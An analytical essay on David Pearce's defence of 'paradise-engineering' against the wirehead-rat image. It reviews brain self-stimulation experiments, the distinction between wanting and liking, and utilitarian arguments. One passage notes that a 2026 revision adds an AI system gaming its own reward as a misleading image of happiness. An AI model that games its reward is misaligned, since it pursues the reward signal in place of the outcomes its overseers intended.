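# David Pearce's essay "Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise-Engineering"

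## The essay and the rat experiments behind it

David Pearce is a British transhumanist philosopher who wants people to use technology to improve human nature. His best-known work, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), is the founding text of what he calls the abolitionist project, a proposal to use biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life, including animals. His shorter essay *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, on his website HedWeb, defends the project against an unflattering comparison between lifelong happiness and a laboratory rat pressing a lever for electrically induced pleasure.

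Hedonic tone is how good or bad an experience feels. Over time, a person's hedonic tone hovers around an average level called the hedonic set-point, and the tendency to drift back to that level after good or bad events is called the hedonic treadmill. Wireheading means stimulating the brain's reward circuits directly, so that reward no longer depends on what happens in the world. Pearce's alternative, paradise-engineering, means redesigning brains, mainly through genes, to raise the set-point and make well-being the normal state.

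### Soma and the rat

Pearce opens by predicting that within a few centuries, genetic engineering and nanotechnology will make it possible to eliminate all suffering. He adds that the last unpleasant experience on Earth, perhaps a minor pain in some obscure marine invertebrate, may even have a known date. He grants that this sounds fanciful, but he worries less about the technical difficulties than about the ideological ones. He thinks that people have learned to justify mental pain, and that they reduce any plan for abolishing it to one of two repellent images.

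The older image is soma, the drug that citizens in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* take to escape reality. Pearce describes it as a cross between a tranquilliser with no hangover and a non-addictive opiate. It compensates people for empty consumerist lives under a ruling genetic caste, and it helps sustain a loveless society in which intellectual progress has stopped. Anyone who has read the novel can therefore object that chemical happiness would deprive a civilisation of most of what made it worth having. Pearce calls Huxley's invention brilliant but "spurious".

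Pearce thinks people find the other image, a rat with an electrode in its brain, even more degrading. In intracranial self-stimulation, a laboratory procedure, an animal or person triggers a current through such an electrode. Pearce describes the rat pressing its lever in an "enraptured frenzy" until it dies of starvation, self-neglect and immunological collapse. He adds that fish, chickens, rabbits, cats, dogs, monkeys and humans will also stimulate themselves if given the chance. Rats already have a bad name, he says, so nobody feels vicarious happiness when watching one in bliss.

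Pearce objects that each image treats one crude way of producing pleasure as representative of all the others. Feeling blissful, he says, "isn't the same as being 'blissed-out'", and part of his case is pharmacological. He writes that in a naturalistic setting, even the crudest drugs that boost dopamine, a chemical messenger central to motivation, tend to make an organism explore more and find a wider range of things rewarding. He also takes MDMA (ecstasy) as a sign that euphoria can bring empathy with it, so that safe and sustainable relatives of the drug might make people kinder as well as happier.

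This part of the essay is more confident than its evidence allows. A few pages later, Pearce reports that rats and monkeys with unlimited access to cocaine, which also raises dopamine, do virtually nothing except press for more. They lose up to 40% of their body weight and die within a month, while animals with unlimited heroin still eat and sleep. His claim that dopamine drugs broaden an animal's interests therefore depends heavily on the words "naturalistic setting", and he cites no experiment for it. The comparison does support the smaller point that one animal in one apparatus is weak evidence about pleasure in general, since by his account heroin and cocaine both mimic electrical stimulation of the reward pathways yet lead to very different behaviour.

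### Why Pearce prefers genes to drugs and electrodes

Pearce asks for better drugs only as an interim measure. He calls drugs and electrodes "dirty and inelegant stopgaps" and compares them to medicines taken in pursuit of perfect physical health, since it would be better to have a body that did not need them.

The reason, Pearce writes, is that a web of negative feedback in the brain keeps well-being from lasting very long, and usually keeps extreme misery from lasting either. In one part of this system, neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region, release dopamine further forward, in the nucleus accumbens. Another messenger, GABA, continuously inhibits those neurons. Opioids weaken that inhibition, while cocaine blocks the transporter that clears dopamine away after its release. Either drug alters one stage of the process for a few hours and leaves the regulating system as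 it was. On his account, durable happiness requires subverting the feedback itself, and he thinks genetic change could raise the set-point for mood far higher.

Pearce also attributes the low set-point to natural selection, because restless discontent helped our ancestors reproduce. Happy and unanxious creatures on the African savannah "typically got outbred or eaten or both". Low spirits may have helped animals that lived in groups, by making them yield to stronger rivals and so avoid fights they would lose. He adds that fear, anger and sadness each carried useful information, a point he developed in later texts into an argument against constant pleasure.

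Pearce argues that permanent bliss would not be boring. He cites electrode stimulation as evidence, which is a little odd because the essay asks readers to stop thinking about electrodes. People tire of food, drink and sex, he says, but stimulation of the pleasure centres "never palls", and boredom becomes impossible because the brain activity that would produce it is missing. The experiments support this for some parts of the brain and contradict it for others.

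He treats disgust similarly. Free-floating highs and lows served no evolutionary purpose, he argues, so they became attached to our representations of things in the world, and we can now feel happy or sick about even the most abstruse ideas. Pearce sees revulsion at the wirehead rat as a product of that history. He may be right, but an evolutionary origin does not make a reaction mistaken or invalidate the reasons someone may have for disliking the prospect of wireheading.

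The last part of the essay describes a future "Post-Darwinian Transition", when people choose genes in advance for their likely effects on behaviour instead of relying on chance mutation for variety. Pearce expects ageing to end, births to become rare, and society to regulate them, since the Earth would otherwise fill up. Under those conditions, gene variants that dispose people to kindness would spread because planners would choose them over variants that promote antisocial behaviour. He calls this sketch a "simplistic parody" and says it leaves out who would make the decisions, what unknown dangers there might be, and whether a botched attempt could make the world worse.

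He then closes by asking whether it is permissible to compel others to suffer once all distress is optional. If someone prefers a life of unbroken happiness, who may force the old biology on them, and by what means? This puts the burden of proof on the defender of suffering, and the question is hard to answer when an adult wants the change. It fits the essay's own programme less well, because Pearce wants well-being to be "genetically predestined", which means that somebody else decides before the person exists. He also foresees the state sanctioning births. He admits that regulated reproduction is abhorrent to libertarian instincts, but does not explain how to reconcile it with his argument about coercion.

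### What Olds and Milner found

The psychologist James Olds experimented on the rat at McGill University in the early 1950s. He had set out to study a part of the midbrain involved in sleep, as he recalled in a 1956 article reproduced on HedWeb's *James Olds* page. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), he put a rat with an implanted electrode in an open field and gave it quarter-second bursts of current from a hand-held button. The rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst. Nobody established for certain where the electrode was, but according to a later review, *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, X-rays put the tip in or near the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus.

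Olds and his colleague Peter Milner published the controlled version in 1954. They used 15 male rats, each with an electrode in one brain region. After three days' recovery from surgery, each rat went into a box where pressing a large lever sent current into its brain. The experimenters used between 0.5 and 5 volts, just enough to noticeably affect each rat's behaviour. Each day they tested the rats for three hours with the current on and half an hour with it off, and gave them no other reward in the box. Afterwards they killed the rats and examined the brains under a microscope to see where the electrodes had been. These details, and the scores below, come from SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes on the paper.

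| Electrode site | Rats | Time spent responding, current on | Time spent responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

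The septal rats pressed the lever for most of the session while it delivered current and largely stopped when it did not. Rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate touched the lever only when the current was off, presumably because the current was unpleasant. The rat with an electrode in the mammillothalamic tract behaved much like the septal rats, and the two cingulate rats showed a weaker preference for the live lever. Current to the hippocampus, corpus callosum or caudate made little difference. Olds and Milner called their control over the septal rats "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" in earlier animal experiments, as quoted in NeuWrite West's neuroscience blog post *Olds & Milner, 1954*.

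The table supports only limited conclusions, because only the septal area had more than two rats and the percentages don't measure how fast the rats pressed. Olds and Milner divided each session into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat responded at least once, so a rat pressing just 120 times an hour, evenly spaced, would have scored 100%. Pearce's figure of 10,000 presses an hour must come from another source.

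### Faster rates, longer sessions and the electrified grid

Much of what people remember about the rats comes from later work, which Olds (1958) reviewed in *Science* in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. The lever was now a pedal, and each press delivered at most half a second of current, so the rat had to let go and press again to get more. When the pedal delivered no current, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding electrode, a rat pressed it 200 times or more even in the first hour.

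The response rate depended on the electrode's site. Rates reached about 200 an hour in the least responsive part of the forebrain, and often 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus. The highest rate, 7,000, came from a region of the tegmentum, in the midbrain. In an early attempt at a random sample, Olds and colleagues placed 76 electrodes around the midbrain and forebrain. Rats worked for the current at 36 of the points, avoided it at 11, and showed no motivational effect at 29. Pearce is therefore right that rewarding sites outnumber unpleasant ones.

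Olds considered the possibility that the rats did not want the current and that a small box with a pedal had set off a compulsion. To test this, he had hungry rats run a maze with the pedal at the far end. Their first run on the first day took over 100 seconds on average, and their first runs on the next three days took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. Each of these runs came before any stimulation that day, so the rats were remembering where the reward was and heading for it, which is hard to explain as a compulsion.

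Olds measured the strength of the drive with the electrified grid that appears in Pearce's essay. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, and then had to cross a grid that shocked its feet to get three more at the opposite lever. The experimenters raised the shock until the rat refused to cross, so the drive did have a limit. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation put up with far more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food and were running for a meal. Olds estimated that the drive was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

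The endurance results are the ones relevant to boredom. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes pressed the lever until they were physically exhausted. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward did not keep up their rate. An animal with a septal electrode, the placement that had made the 1954 paper famous, pressed about 1,000 times when it had one hour a day, and about the same number when it had the whole day. Olds called this genuine satiation. Pearce's "never palls" is therefore true of the hypothalamus but not of the septal area, and a defender of lifelong bliss would need to know why they differ.

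The animals' bodily needs still affected their response to the current. At some sites, hungry rats pressed faster than full ones. One castrated rat with an electrode in its caudate nucleus ignored even strong currents when its hormone levels were low, but worked for weak ones after a testosterone injection. Olds concluded that the stimulation activated circuits that normally serve food and sex.

### The rats that starved

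Experiments on whether rats would neglect themselves to death for brain stimulation date mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, and the choice each one offered the animal matters a great deal. Rossi and Stutz review them in *The self-deprivation phenomenon* (1978) before adding their own. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy let food-deprived rats press freely for food or for brain stimulation, and reported that some starved themselves. In the same year Spies made hungry rats choose between the two and found that those with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus preferred stimulation even after long deprivation, while those with rewarding electrodes elsewhere did not.

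Rossi and Stutz gave 16 rats such a choice after keeping them without water for 23 and a half hours a day. In the remaining half hour, each rat had two levers on facing walls, one for a tenth of a millilitre of water and the other for a third of a second of current. The test ran for four days. After a rest, the experimenters repeated it with food pellets instead of water. Eight rats almost entirely neglected the water, and the same eight later neglected the food. The other eight drank and ate at a steady rate.

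Rossi and Stutz tested whether the rats had neglected food and water because the current switched off hunger and thirst. They recorded each rat's pattern of self-stimulation on tape and played it back into the animal's brain while only the water or food lever was working. The rats pressed for food and water about as much as before, or more, so they had evidently still been hungry and thirsty, and had preferred the current. Seven of the eight self-depriving rats had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a thick tract of reward fibres, and the eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area. None of the rats that kept eating and drinking had an electrode in the bundle. The self-depriving rats had also pressed faster for current before the contest began, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of electrode position from that of reward strength, as Rossi and Stutz acknowledge.

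Pearce's rat is a composite. The grid and the day and night of unbroken pressing are accurate. He gives no source for the rate of 10,000 presses an hour, which is well above the 7,000 that Olds reported in 1958, though a later laboratory may have recorded it. Death from self-neglect has the weakest support. Rossi and Stutz's rats could eat or drink only during the one half hour when the current was also available, so time spent on one reward was lost to the other. An animal that loses weight on that schedule might well starve if it continued, but this doesn't show that the animal would starve if food and current were both available all day. The rat that Olds left running for 48 hours stopped to sleep. Pearce gives a time of death only for the animals on cocaine, which he says die within a month.

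None of this weakens Pearce's main argument, and some of it helps. If half the rats in an experiment kept eating and drinking with a working electrode in their heads, then self-destruction results from strong stimulation at particular sites under a particular feeding schedule, not from pleasure itself.

### The text and its 2026 revision

HedWeb dates the essay to 1999, when it appeared on a companion site, wireheading.com. The current page must include later revisions, because it opens with a remark the Dalai Lama made at a neuroscience congress in November 2005. He said he would be the first patient if an electrode could remove negative emotions without risk and without impairing intelligence or the critical mind. Pearce has also kept adjusting the wording. In an archived copy of *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, he writes that MDMA releases "pro-social oxytocin" along with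 serotonin and dopamine, but the version now on HedWeb omits the oxytocin. The changes are small and the argument is the same in both versions, but any given sentence may have been written well after 1999.

A much larger change came with *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (2026), a rewritten essay that carries the line "Author David Pearce". It adds sections on brain implants, psychedelics and the genetics of well-being. It also adds the AI system that games its own reward as a third misleading image, alongside soma and the rat. Pearce did not write the new version in the ordinary sense. A transcript elsewhere on HedWeb records a one-sentence request for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to update the essay for 2026. Claude replied with a finished file and a list of additions that matches the published page.

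Pearce may have edited the result, and he presumably endorses its general drift, since he put his name on it. But the request contained no argument or notes, so the reasoning in the revision is Claude's reconstruction of what Pearce would say, which is weaker evidence of his views than the texts he wrote himself. The two versions also differ on what the rat feels. In Pearce's essay the rat is enraptured and the stimulation "stays exhilarating", while in Claude's revision the rat is "urgently miserable", driven by a craving it cannot satisfy.

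## Why Pearce prefers varying happiness to constant pleasure

In his 1999 HedWeb essay, Pearce only hints at what would be wrong with constant pleasure if someone could deliver it cleanly. He predicts "gradients" of lifelong well-being in the opening paragraph without explaining the word. Much later in the essay, he notes that unpleasant feelings once carried useful information, and remarks that we could either abolish the way they feel or move them to "a more exalted plane of well-being". In later talks and essays, he spelled out the argument that pleasure can't guide anyone's behaviour if it never varies.

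### A compass stuck on north

Pearce opens BLTC's 2006 essay *Life in the Far North* by quoting the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert's objection to permanent happiness. Gilbert advises running away from any pill that would make you permanently happy, because he sees emotion as a compass, and "a compass that is perpetually stuck on north is worthless".

Pearce agrees that feelings guide behavior but denies that his proposal would stop them from doing so. He replies that people with chronic depression are very unhappy, yet some of their days are less terrible than others, and the difference can still guide them. A few unusually happy people seem to be guided in the same way by differences in how happy they feel. Pearce also quotes a much older version of the idea from David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, that pleasure alone, "in its various degrees", would be enough to make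 animals look after themselves.

Pearce made the general argument in talks given in 2007 and published that year as HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project*. He said that direct stimulation of the reward centres "destroys informational sensitivity to environmental stimuli". In his view, responding intelligently to the world depends on noticing differences in hedonic tone, not its absolute level. He borrows a definition of information as a "difference that makes a difference". This is consistent with information theory, in which a signal with only one possible value carries zero bits, however strong it is.

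A mind could therefore run on gradients of misery, on today's mixture of pleasure and pain, or on what Pearce calls gradients of bliss, a mental life that is always pleasant, though how pleasant it is depends on events. All three would keep the mind informed, but only gradients of bliss would do so without suffering.

Six years later, Pearce wrote in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* that intracranial self-stimulation is inconsistent with intelligence or critical insight because it is "uniformly rewarding". That doesn't quite describe Olds's rats, which got current only when they pressed the pedal and clearly acted on the difference. This one gradient in reward was so large that it outweighed most of the others. Pearce's argument works better against an imagined device that keeps the current on whatever the animal does, and the rest of this section uses "wireheading" in that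 sense.

### Adding a hundred to everything

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers (not Pearce's), suppose that skipping lunch feels like −5 and eating it feels like +5. If genetic engineers add 100 to both, skipping lunch feels like 95 and eating it like 105. The gap is still 10, so a person who does whatever feels better still eats. Wireheading sets both to 105. At lunchtime, the wirehead feels as good as the person who is eating, but has no difference in feeling to guide the choice between eating and skipping lunch.

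Most choices also have later consequences. A standard way to model this is to give every moment a reward and to count later rewards for less, multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by *g*^*t*, where the discount factor *g* is at least 0 and less than 1. The value of an action is the sum of all the discounted rewards that follow it. In a task that never ends, adding a constant *c* to every reward adds

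*c* + *cg* + *cg*² + … = *c*/(1 − *g*)

to the value of every action. With *g* = 0.9 and *c* = 100, each action gains exactly 1,000. Two actions worth 20 and 35 become worth 1,020 and 1,035, and the better one is still better.

Pearce promises roughly this about taste. In the talk on HedWeb, he says that someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could keep that preference at a much higher set-point. But the arithmetic above only covers an equal rise for everything, and Pearce would personally like to go further. He wants a "re-encephalisation of emotion", in which people rewrite what they take pleasure in so that, for example, status contests become less appealing and kindness more so. That would deliberately change the ranking, so the arithmetic offers no reassurance to anyone who worries about losing their present values.

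The result also fails if the task can end. Suppose each step in a maze gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. Leaving in 3 steps gives a total of −3 and wandering for 10 steps gives −10, so an agent leaves as quickly as it can. If 100 is added to the reward for every step, each step gives 99. Leaving in 3 steps then gives 297 and wandering for 10 gives 990, so the same agent stays as long as it can, because a longer route collects the bonus more often.

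For a happy person, most tasks aren't like the maze. Someone who finishes the washing-up still enjoys the extra 100 while doing the next thing, but death would end it. Five years of life at 3 a year total 15, and ten years at 1 a year total 10, so the shorter life is better. With 100 added to every year, the totals become 515 and 1,010, and the longer life is much better. On this model, much happier people would have more to lose by dying and would take fewer risks with their lives, including risks for a cause or a discovery. Pearce looks forward to the end of ageing and might welcome most of that caution, but a uniform rise in mood would by itself have changed people's priorities.

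The lunch example also assumes that the brain registers differences between feelings, not proportions. A feeling of 105 is only about a tenth better than one of 95, so if proportions matter, adding a constant would make our options harder to tell apart. Pearce (2017) suggests in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, a collection of his essays, that engineers could widen the range of feeling as well as raise it, even if the worst feelings were then better than today's best.

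### Burns and other alarms

A weak signal is enough for choosing between composers, but a burn has to make a person drop everything else at once. If ordinary life averages 0 and a burn feels like −1,000, adding 100 to everything leaves the burn at −900, which is still agony. To lift the burn above zero and keep the 1,000-point gap, engineers would have to raise ordinary life above 1,000.

Alternatively, they could compress the bottom of the scale, so that ordinary life feels like 100 and a burn feels like 1. The burn would still rank last, and a person with time to think would still avoid it. But the gap would shrink from 1,000 to 99, and a strong enough pleasure might outweigh the burn. Pearce therefore needs the enormous increases in well-being that he predicts, or he must accept weaker alarms.

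In *The Fate of the Meat World*, a set of slides for a talk, Pearce notes that people born without the ability to feel pain can behave riskily. He suggests replacing pain with either a sharp dip in an otherwise extreme sense of bodily well-being or a "smart" prosthesis that detects damage and makes the body avoid it, with a manual override. The override is a harder design problem than the slides suggest, because some people will switch the prosthesis off when they shouldn't, but without an override, people couldn't stop it from controlling their bodies.

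Pearce thinks that dips in pleasure could warn of danger at least as powerfully as suffering does, and that even a steep dip would hurt only if pleasure and pain were "merely relative". He believes that the scale has a real zero point, which he calls hedonic zero, and that only experiences below it are bad in themselves. Chronic depression gives some support to this view. If feelings were purely relative, a depressed person's less terrible days would feel good, but they generally just feel less terrible. By the same reasoning, a less wonderful day in a blissful life needn't feel bad.

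People who stress contrast have some evidence too. According to *The Other Side of Happiness*, painful experiences make the pleasures that follow them more intense. That might mean a life without pain would have duller pleasures, but it doesn't show that a fall from great to moderate pleasure is painful. Disappointment is a harder case for Pearce, because it feels bad and people feel it when they get less than they expected, even if what they got was nice.

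Pearce expects engineers to remove disappointment too. In a social media reply collected by HedWeb (2026), he says that our successors may be physiologically unable to feel dissatisfied, though something else could serve the same function. He adds, "Compare lovemaking: peaks and dips, but generically pleasurable throughout." He grants that the dips are less sublime than the peaks and, in that sense, less satisfactory.

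The comparison with lovers works well for ordinary guidance. Lovers constantly respond to small changes in pleasure, and the less intense moments don't hurt. But these dips are small, and none has to make a person pull a hand off a hot stove. Whether a dip could do that without feeling awful is an empirical question, and there is not yet anyone in whom to test it.

### Who would raise the children?

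Pearce also objects that wireheading wouldn't last. Wireheads "don't want to raise baby wireheads", he says in the 2007 talk, so natural selection would work against any inherited inclination to become one. Wireheading is therefore not evolutionarily stable, meaning that a minority who kept having children would eventually replace a population of wireheads.

The same worry applies to contented people, since Pearce attributes our low set-point for happiness to natural selection. If contentment still leads people to have fewer children, selection should make a very happy population less happy again, though more slowly than it would eliminate wireheads.

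Pearce's answer is the planned reproduction of the Post-Darwinian Transition. In HedWeb's text of the talk, he expects parents to do the selecting, but doesn't expect selection to become any gentler. He says most parents want happy children, who are also more fun to bring up. Even a slight preference for children a little happier than themselves should raise the set-point over the generations, he adds, if the children partly inherit that preference.

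Pearce's argument is a reasonable defence of contented people, though he admits that it isn't rigorous. But it would also support the case for wireheads. Once planners decide who is born, it hardly matters whether wireheads want babies, because other people can create and raise the children. Electrodes also aren't inherited, so a society could bring up its children in the ordinary way and offer them the implant at fifty.

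The only part of the objection that still stands is Pearce's prediction that few people would choose constant bliss for a child. He is probably right, since it would be strange to raise a baby who was equally delighted by everything. But this is a guess about parents' tastes and doesn't follow from evolutionary theory. Even a sound evolutionary argument would only show which way of life will last, which may not be the best one.

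The plan also depends on almost everyone taking part. Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025) is an interview marking thirty years since Pearce's manifesto. In it, Pearce says that the old genomes will persist indefinitely unless all prospective parents worldwide accept germ-line editing, which changes the DNA that children inherit. He thinks progress stalled after He Jiankui, a scientist in China, produced the first gene-edited babies. A June 2026 *Nature* news report, which Pearce links to in his 2026 posts on HedWeb, covered the first precise genome editing of human embryos and described the technique as far from ready for the clinic. Until nearly everyone plans their children in this way, natural selection will continue to act on those who don't, and whatever kept happy people rare in the past may still have that effect.

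### Handing the work to machines

Pearce doubts his own case against wireheading. In the 2007 talk he says that his dismissal "may be too quick", because people in the far future might leave everything unpleasant or mundane to computers, prostheses and robots while they enjoyed uniform bliss. He makes the same concession in the compass essay, where he says that you need a compass only until you reach your destination.

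This concedes a lot, because Pearce already believes that a system can detect and avoid harm without feeling anything. His proposal for smart prostheses depends on it. His example is a silicon robot programmed to avoid corrosive acid, which it does without agony. If a robot can act on signals it doesn't feel, a person with the right implant could too, and could therefore be constantly blissful and still behave intelligently. The information argument would then rule out constant bliss only for creatures that still use their feelings as a guide. Pearce more or less accepted this in 2026, when he wrote that uniform well-being would mean "decommissioning the signalling role of hedonic tone altogether", perhaps by leaving everything to AI that feels nothing. He called that option more radical than the one he explores.

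His remaining reason for preferring gradients is that he thinks it more prudent to aim for great happiness and great intelligence together, at least until people understand the full implications of what they are doing. He considers maximising happiness far less morally urgent than ending suffering. He could have added that people in constant bliss would feel no unease if their machines began to fail, so no feeling would prompt them to check.

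The scheme also assumes that the machines don't suffer, since otherwise it would only move the suffering to them. Pearce is confident that digital computers can't suffer, because he thinks a unified mind depends on quantum effects that ordinary computing can't reproduce. He acknowledges that this is a minority view, and says in the interview with Joy that if he is wrong, the abolitionist project as he conceives it "would be transformed".

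### Utilitronium and the priority of suffering

Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible total of pleasure minus pain, so even a planet of blissful people might be a poor use of matter to them. In the 2013 piece, Pearce argues that a consistent classical utilitarian should apparently want to convert the world into utilitronium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much uniform pleasure as possible. In what he calls a utilitronium shockwave, self-replicating probes would then spread the process across the galaxy and beyond at close to the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe put the remaining matter out of reach. The shockwave might be thousands of years away, but he thinks a classical utilitarian should still work towards it, because later happiness counts just as much.

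The information argument gives no reason to reject utilitronium, which makes no decisions and so has no use for signals. Pearce says that even strict classical utilitarians must work for gradients of bliss in the foreseeable future, presumably because intelligent beings have to design the probes. But on that view, varied happiness is only a stage on the way to uniform happiness.

Pearce also has some sympathy for utilitronium. He suggests that people recoil from it partly because they would lose themselves, yet they rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lose their sense of identity during it. He thinks the prospect could motivate only the rare person who loves simple, elegant systems. As a compromise, he imagines converting everything outside the region where people live into utilitronium. Most of them would presumably be indifferent, as people today would be if someone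 converted a rock on the far side of the moon.

Pearce feels no duty to do any of this because he is a negative utilitarian, which means he gives priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that a strict negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, since that would end all suffering. In a reply included in his 2017 collection, Pearce says that classical utilitarians are the ones who must erase Ord, his memories and all of civilisation to make room for utilitronium. A negative utilitarian, he argues, has no duties left once suffering is gone and can leave a happy civilisation alone.

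Pearce adds a thought experiment about a genie who offers him ever-growing bliss in return for Ord's ever-growing agony. A classical utilitarian has to accept the offer as long as the bliss grows faster than the agony. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* quotes Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, who grants that many common objections to it have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, and so do little to decide between the two theories.

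That doesn't answer Ord's objection. Pearce himself says it would have been better for nothing to have existed than for life to have evolved with so much suffering. His reasons for not wanting to end the world are practical. The world has no off switch, plotting to destroy it would cause more misery, and only humans or their successors could ever relieve the suffering of wild animals. These are sensible reasons for someone in our position, but they wouldn't apply to a being that could end everything painlessly.

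The version of the theory that Pearce accepts also has a difficulty. In the 2025 interview he calls himself a "lexical" negative utilitarian and explains that, on this view, happiness breaks the tie when levels of suffering are equal. A mass of utilitronium with a million units of happiness and no suffering therefore ranks above a civilisation that has abolished suffering and contains 1,000 units of happiness. Pearce can't reply that converting the civilisation into utilitronium would frighten its members, because by his own design they are incapable of distress.

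Pearce can avoid this problem by dropping the tiebreaker, and elsewhere in the interview he does say that abolishing experience below hedonic zero is all that matters ethically. But then gradients of bliss and utilitronium are ethically equal, and his preference for gradients must have another basis, such as caution or people's wish to go on being themselves.

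## Would lifelong happiness make people passive?

Happy people could use differences in pleasure to judge which option is better, but they might not care enough to act on that judgment. Someone who feels wonderful on the sofa may see little reason to get up. Critics of lifelong bliss also worry that people would get bored, repeat the same few pleasures, or stop caring about anything except how they feel. Pearce replies to all of these worries, and his reply on boredom relies on the example of the self-stimulating rat.

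### Boredom

In the original essay on HedWeb, Pearce claims that stimulation "never palls". In his 2007 talk, also on HedWeb, he goes further and says that self-stimulation is just as rewarding after two days as after two minutes, with no "physiological or subjective tolerance" (the gradual loss of a stimulus's effect with repetition).

Olds's rats with hypothalamic electrodes fit this description, but his rats with septal electrodes do not. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* adds a story from the researcher Eliot Gardner about macaques that refused to let go of the device that stimulated their reward fibres. The experimenter couldn't pull it from a monkey's grip and had to wait for the animal to let go. Eventually a mechanic on the air-force base where they worked pulled the device away with a motor made for retracting landing gear.

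These observations show how fast an animal works for the current, how long it keeps going and how hard it resists losing the current. They are good evidence that the animal doesn't want to do something else, which is a large part of not being bored. But they don't show that the thousandth pulse feels as good as the first, so Pearce has no basis for the word "subjective". Two days is also a short trial for a proposal about whole lifetimes.

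Pearce doesn't really need the claim. If pleasure varied, a task could become slightly less delightful the longer it went on, and a person would move to something better, which would serve the purpose of boredom without the unpleasantness.

### Wanting and liking

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, explains why an animal might work hard for something it barely enjoys. He distinguishes "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the pull that makes a reward or a sign of it hard to resist. He puts both words in quotation marks because either process can occur without conscious feeling. "Wanting" also differs from having a considered goal, although the two usually go together.

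Researchers measure "liking" from facial expressions. According to *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, rodents, non-human primates and human infants respond to sweet and bitter tastes with many of the same expressions. Researchers can therefore inject a drug into a rat's brain and check whether sugar produces more "liking" expressions than before.

Using this method, Berridge and his colleagues found small "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat. Opioids and cannabis-like messengers injected into a hotspot doubled or tripled the "liking" reactions to sweetness, but dopamine never increased them. Just outside the hotspot, the same injections made rats want rewards more, but the rats liked the taste no more than before, and sometimes less. The hotspots also had to work together. If the experimenters stimulated one while suppressing another, "liking" didn't rise,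 although "wanting" still could.

In another experiment, rats learned that when a lever appeared, they would get a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea. They found it disgusting and shrank from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium overnight, which the rats had never experienced before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it. They wanted the salt water before they had tasted it again, even though they had found it disgusting every time they'd had it.

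Berridge cites a study in which people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions, and chose them over salt water, even when the dose was too low for them to feel any effect. An animal that presses a lever for more brain stimulation therefore wants it, but may not enjoy it. Berridge thinks the reward electrodes of the 1960s "may actually not have caused much pleasure". When experimenters gave rats free stimulation through such electrodes, the rats started to eat, drink, mate or behave like parents.

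This undermines Pearce's answer on boredom. In the original essay, he says that wanting and pleasure have partly separate circuits and that some researchers link dopamine mainly to wanting. But a few paragraphs later, he treats stimulation of the dopamine system as pure pleasure that never gets tedious.

The 2026 revision on HedWeb makes the conflict more obvious. It applies Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking to the rat, and argues that the animal is driven by wanting that liking can't satisfy, so its frenzy doesn't show what a happier life would feel like. This is a good defence of paradise-engineering against comparisons with the rat, but if the rat isn't in bliss, its stamina is not evidence that bliss never gets dull. The revision's description of the rat as "urgently miserable" also goes well beyond Berridge, since an animal can want something badly without suffering.

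The same distinction between wanting and liking makes passive bliss a more realistic danger. If wanting can rise without liking, engineers might also raise liking without wanting. In the original essay, Pearce writes that activating certain opioid receptors induces "emotionally self-sufficient bliss", which sounds much like the state of the person on the sofa. The revision acknowledges that a creature full of pleasure but without motivation would be a wirehead in the bad sense, and proposes preserving or even enriching the wanting system.

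In the hotspot experiments, the drugs amplified the pleasure of a sweet taste, so the rats' enjoyment still depended on what they were tasting. This helps Pearce's case, because engineers might likewise be able to increase pleasure while keeping it responsive to the world. But nobody has sustained this over the lifetime of a rat or a person.

### People with electrodes

Pearce writes that electrode self-stimulation by humans in the laboratory doesn't lead to "uncontrolled hedonistic excess and death", and that only depressed or "deeply malaise-ridden" people do it compulsively. If so, a society of happy people would have little to fear from self-stimulation.

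Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, was one of the first to let patients stimulate their own brains. In 1963 he described two of them in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* and concluded that people will press a button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One man pressed most often at a site where the current made him feel that he was about to recover a memory, and he kept pressing because he never quite recovered it.

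Heath's most notorious patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and a long history of suicidal depression. According to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), in 1972 Heath wanted to find out whether pleasurable stimulation would lead B-19 to have sex with a female prostitute. The experiment is now infamous as an attempt at conversion therapy. B-19 said the stimulation gave him pleasure, alertness and warmth, and he protested whenever someone took the control unit away.

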